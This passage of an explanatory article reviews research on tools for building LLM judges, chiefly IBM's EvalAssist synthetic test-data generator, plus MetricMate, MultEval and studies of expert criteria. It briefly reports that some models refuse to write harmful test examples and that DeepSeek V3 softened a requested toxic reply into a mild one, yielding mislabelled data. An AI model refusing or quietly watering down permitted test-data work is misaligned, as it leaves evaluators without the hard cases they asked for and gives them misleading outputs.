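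Practitioners who chose direct assessment liked the control and the separate verdict on each output. One pointed out that a ranking always has a winner, even if every output is bad. Those who chose pairwise comparison found it easier to write one sentence than a rubric, especially for summaries, where quality is hard to define. A participant who preferred neither would use a rubric for classification or compliance and a ranking to find the best answer.

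In the workshop paper, Ashktorab and colleagues summarise that people preferred direct assessment for structured tasks and pairwise comparison for subjective ones. That is a sensible reading of the comments, but participants voted only once, at the end of the study, so the vote does not show what they would have picked for each task. Users' preferences are also a poor guide to accuracy, since in IBM's earlier tests the judges were generally better at pairwise comparison.

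### What the team recommends

Ashktorab and colleagues suggest that future tools let people switch between the strategies or combine them, for example by using a rubric to filter out bad outputs and then ranking the rest. No participant tried this combination in the study. The researchers also want tools to test a criterion on several judges and show the results side by side, so users wouldn't have to switch judges by hand. But this would also make it easier to pick a judge that just happens to agree with the user on the examples tested, unless the user checks that judge on new ones.

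The team repeats requests from the EvaluLLM interviews to show users the judge's prompt and offer criteria they can adapt. It also suggests correcting entries that do not fit the format and warning users about self-enhancement and verbosity bias, but notes that there is little research on how people respond to such warnings.

The remedy for over-specific criteria is more varied test data. Ashktorab and colleagues propose that users upload a large dataset and let the tool pick a diverse sample, so that a criterion for summaries has to work on several articles from the start. But many users don't have enough suitable data, and Do's *LLM-as-a-Judge* describes a later EvalAssist feature that generates test examples for them.

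## How can users test a criterion on more than a few examples?

EvalAssist's synthetic data tool uses a language model to write test examples, so a user with only a few outputs can try a criterion on many more. Santillán Cooper, Ashktorab and colleagues presented the tool in *Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) at EMNLP, a language-processing conference.

### Why practitioners distrusted synthetic data

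Before building the tool, the team interviewed five IBM practitioners about their use of synthetic data. Four avoided it for final evaluation or treated it as a last resort. The fifth, an AI engineer, used it often, for instance to expand a client's 10 question-and-answer pairs to 30.

They worried that testing could be circular. If the same model writes both the test examples and the answers under test, the examples may contain only what that model already handles well. Self-enhancement bias makes this worse when the model is also the judge. They also worried that errors would build up. One engineer called synthetic data a "copy of a copy" because each round of generation can add bias to what came before. Many also doubted that a model could write ambiguous examples, which test a criterion hardest, or capture the meaning of a word like "inclusive", on which EvalAssist's own users had disagreed.

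Still, they thought synthetic data could help if a tool dealt with these problems. They asked for control over length and tone, personas such as an "angry customer", and small batches of three to five examples to check before generating more. They also wanted reasons for each label and a way to upload documents.

The tool offers length settings, personas and small batches. Users can also pick one model to write the examples and another to judge them, which reduces the circularity of a model judging its own examples. But the published prompts don't include a request for reasons. The paper's abstract lists grounding in retrieved documents as a feature, but none of the generation steps described in the paper uses a user's documents, and the paper leaves adding real examples to the prompt for future work. So the tool least addresses these practitioners' main concern, which was staying close to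 real data.

### From a rubric to a test example

Santillán Cooper and colleagues illustrate the tool with an invented engineer, John, who is building a customer-support chatbot and wants a judge to catch toxic replies. Privacy rules prevent him from testing the judge on real customer conversations.

John clicks "Generate test data" and chooses question answering as the task, rather than summarization or the generic option. He sets the domain to customer support and the persona to a customer service agent, and picks a length, from one or two sentences up to nine. Finally, he enters how many examples he wants for each option in his rubric (Yes for toxic, No for not toxic) and how many borderline cases, which fall between the two.

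The model then works in three steps:

1. If John asked for borderline cases, it reads the criterion and writes a definition of "borderline".
2. It writes the context, in this case a customer's question.
3. It writes replies to that question, each aimed at one option or at the borderline definition.

The tool never shows John the borderline definition. In the paper's example, the model named the category "Potentially Toxic" and described it as text with sarcasm, indirect language or humour that people might misread, but no direct insults. John might well disagree with this definition or want to copy part of it into his rubric, so it would be useful to show it to him.

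Each run produces only one context, and every reply in the run answers it. That makes the replies easy to compare, but ten replies to the same billing question test the criterion on only one question. To catch an over-specific criterion, a user has to run the generator several times and check that the contexts differ.

In the story, John finds that his criterion flags replies that repeat a customer's angry words to show empathy. He rewrites it to allow such replies and, after several more rounds, is confident enough to deploy the chatbot. The story shows how the team intends people to use the tool, but it isn't evidence that the tool finds such faults in practice. A real user in John's position would have good reason to be less confident, because he hasn't tested the judge on any real conversations.

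Users can also edit an example by highlighting part of it and choosing one of four actions. "Rephrase" rewords the selection but keeps its meaning, "Elaborate" adds detail and "Shorten" condenses it. "Regenerate" replaces the selection with a contrasting version, such as "women" for "men" or "difficult" for "easy". The user then accepts or rejects the change.

Regenerate is the most useful of these for testing a judge because it changes only one thing. If a verdict flips when "men" becomes "women", the user has found a bias. In the paper's example, the model turns an insulting first sentence into a friendly offer of help. The rest of the reply still tells the customer that they perhaps shouldn't be using the internet, so it is a good test of whether a polite opening misleads the judge.

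All of this works only for direct assessment. The team plans to add pairwise comparison later.

### A "toxic" reply that is barely negative

The paper's appendix prints the prompts and DeepSeek V3's replies. The customer asks how to update billing information. The prompt requires an answer that strictly fits the Yes option, meaning one that people could find offensive, profane or controversial. DeepSeek V3 replies that the process "can feel a bit cumbersome", that the system "might be a little finicky", and that a patient customer should manage.

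Hardly anyone would call that toxic, and the right answer under the rubric's wording is probably No. The appendix introduces the example as borderline, but the prompt specifies Yes and omits the borderline definition. The team may have printed the wrong prompt (the appendix also gives the domain as news media in one place and customer support in another), or the model may have softened its reply. Santillán Cooper and colleagues report that some models refuse to write examples they classify as harmful, so the examples a user most needs for testing a toxicity criterion may be the hardest to get.

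Whatever the cause, the option a user requested is not a reliable label. Suppose John asks for ten toxic replies and three come out as mild as this one. A judge that gets all ten right will match only seven of the requested labels. If John trusts the labels, he may broaden his criterion until it counts ordinary complaints about software as toxic. He needs to read each example and decide on the expected result before he sees the judge's verdict, which uses up some of the time the generator saved.

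Formatting failures are easier to spot. The tool asks the model to write in JSON, a strict format that software can read. The team had six models each generate ten borderline cases for a simple criterion, whether a response gives the temperature in both Fahrenheit and Celsius. Mixtral Large produced invalid JSON 40 per cent of the time because it added comments, GPT-4o 20 per cent because it left out quotation marks, and Granite 3.3 8B 10 per cent. Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and DeepSeek V3 never failed.

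Ten attempts are too few to rank the models. A model that fails a quarter of the time would still complete ten attempts without a failure about 6 per cent of the time. Running the generation again often fixes a failure. A mislabelled example is worse because its JSON is valid, so nothing warns the user.

### A pilot with two direct comparisons

Five people took part in the pilot study. Three used EvalAssist without the generator, and two used it both with and without. They thought aloud while evaluating outputs for bias, politeness, coherence or toxicity.

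Without the generator, many participants struggled to invent test cases on the spot. Those given a dataset written by people still had to read through it to find suitable examples, which limited how much it helped. One participant who had the generator found the work faster and "less cognitively demanding".

This is early evidence, from the two people who could compare the versions, that the tool is convenient. The pilot provides no evidence that the resulting criteria lead to better judgments. To test this, the team could have some users write criteria with generated examples and others without, then run all the criteria on real outputs that independent people had graded.

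### Whose criteria are being tested?

More examples can show that a judge applies John's idea of toxicity consistently, but not whether his customers would share that idea. A project at the Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab deals with the earlier step of how people arrive at criteria. Toby Li and Diego Gómez-Zará of the University of Notre Dame lead it with Ashktorab and Werner Geyer of IBM.

The project produced MetricMate, a tool for working out criteria from examples. In *MetricMate*, a 2025 workshop paper, Gebreegziabher, Chiang and colleagues began with a study of six people, mostly software engineers. Each read up to 50 exchanges between patients and a hospital intake chatbot and wrote criteria for the chatbot. One wanted it to skip "chit chat" such as saying sorry that the patient felt unwell, but two others counted the same remarks as empathy. Participants also found it much easier to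 spot a bad reply than to explain what was wrong with it.

MetricMate lets users start by sorting examples into groups. A language model describes what sets the groups apart and suggests criteria. The user can then split a broad criterion such as "friendliness" into smaller checks, such as whether a chatbot greets the patient, and see examples that pass and fail each one. If the judge gets an example wrong, the user corrects the verdict, and the tool includes the correction in the judge's prompt when it evaluates the full dataset. If the judge agrees with the user on those corrected examples, that is little evidence of its accuracy, because its prompt already contains the answers. The workshop paper left a formal user study to later work.

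A follow-up tool lets several people write criteria together. For *MultEval*, Chiang, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) first interviewed ten people who had evaluated language models in teams. One person or group usually had the final say, and it was not always the one who knew the subject. One participant recalled a team whose developers kept only the requirements they thought the model could handle.

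In MultEval, users try out changes in private, then propose them to the group with examples attached. The tool can also sort a dataset so that the most dissimilar examples come first. This ordering is close to the diverse sample that Ashktorab and colleagues wanted for EvalAssist, and it uses the team's existing data instead of generating more.

Chiang and colleagues watched four teaching experts use MultEval for half an hour to write criteria for a chatbot that advises instructors. The experts first discussed their separate lists and agreed on vocabulary. They struggled to decide how specific the criteria should be, and one suspected that small wording changes made no difference to the judge. They also resisted appointing an administrator because "we're all equal", but changed their minds once the work began. The person they chose saw the job as logistical, although the software gave the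 administrator the final decision on every criterion.

The group had few disagreements. Its members shared a profession and an employer, so the session gives little evidence of how well the tool would work when, for example, a lawyer and a marketing manager disagree about what counts as "inclusive".

### What experts notice and models miss

Subject experts write different criteria from language models. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024) compared criteria from ten experts (dietitians and mathematics teachers), ten lay users and five language models. The study had no IBM authors and received funding from the US Department of Agriculture, although two of its authors also worked on MetricMate. The final version appeared at the CHI conference in 2026.

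Everyone wrote criteria from the task prompt alone, then revised them after reading three outputs. For a question about breakfast cereal, a dietitian required less than 20 per cent of the recommended daily value for added sugar and at least 10 per cent for fibre and for protein. A lay user wanted every ingredient listed. A model wrote a criterion requiring "a detailed assessment" of the added sugar, which gives a judge little to check.

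The models mostly restated the prompt and, after seeing the outputs, described what was already there. People also reacted to what was missing or wrong. When an output recommended diets that one dietitian considered harmful, she added a criterion that ruled them out, which no model did.

EvalAssist generates borderline cases from the criterion's wording, so they are well suited to testing distinctions the user has already made. Users who rely on these cases are less likely to discover something they left out of the criterion, which a subject expert such as a dietitian may notice at once.

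Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write criteria before they see outputs, so that the outputs don't narrow their standards. EvaluLLM's users had found that hard and wanted to see outputs first. Both can be right, since the dietitians had professional standards to draw on and a person judging headlines may not. Szymanski's study did not test whether the experts' criteria made a judge more accurate. It also used models from 2024 with only minimal instructions, so current models with better prompts might do more than restate the task.

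Involving experts is difficult in practice. For *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues followed a university team for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot to advise teachers. The study had no IBM authors, but the Notre Dame-IBM lab helped fund it.

In workshops, the experts were supposed to improve the criteria the judge used to grade the chatbot, but they often lost track of this and thought about how they wanted the chatbot to behave. They made only small edits because they could not immediately see how changing a criterion affected the scores. EvalAssist would have helped because it lets users rerun the judge after each change.

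Grading whole conversations was so tedious that the developers took it over from the experts. Some experts also worried about giving away their knowledge. One described handing over "all my tips and tricks" to a system that might take their job.

The same team ran short of expert material, so it used a model to expand the more than 130 dialogues it had collected from experts to 1,000 for training. It didn't have time to evaluate the synthetic dialogues directly and looked only at how the chatbot performed after training on them, which is the kind of shortcut the IBM practitioners had feared.

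### What users should write down

Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, offer 45 questions for people who use language models as judges, arranged on five cards. The questions come from a review of earlier research, and the paper reports no trial of whether answering them improves an evaluation. Several apply directly to EvalAssist's users:

- How did you choose and validate the criteria, what do they miss, and whose values do they reflect?
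- How did you create the test set, and does it include hard cases?
- Did you change the criteria after testing, and how did you decide when to stop?

Chehbouni and colleagues recommend a test set that combines a random sample of cases with deliberately hard ones. EvalAssist's generator can supply hard cases, but the random sample has to come from the real texts the judge will evaluate.

It also helps to report the judge's accuracy on the two sets separately. Suppose a judge is right on 95 per cent of ordinary replies and 60 per cent of borderline ones. It scores 77.5 per cent on a test set with equal numbers of each, but if only one real reply in twenty is borderline, it will be right about 93 per cent of the time in use. From the lower figure, John would think his judge is much worse than it is, and he couldn't learn from either figure that it gets two in five borderline replies wrong.

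John may still be able to use a real sample despite his privacy problem. EvalAssist and its judge can both run locally, so staff who already have permission to read customer conversations may be able to grade some of them in-house. If they can't, he should record that he tested the judge only on synthetic text, which model wrote it, and how many of the requested labels he had to correct.
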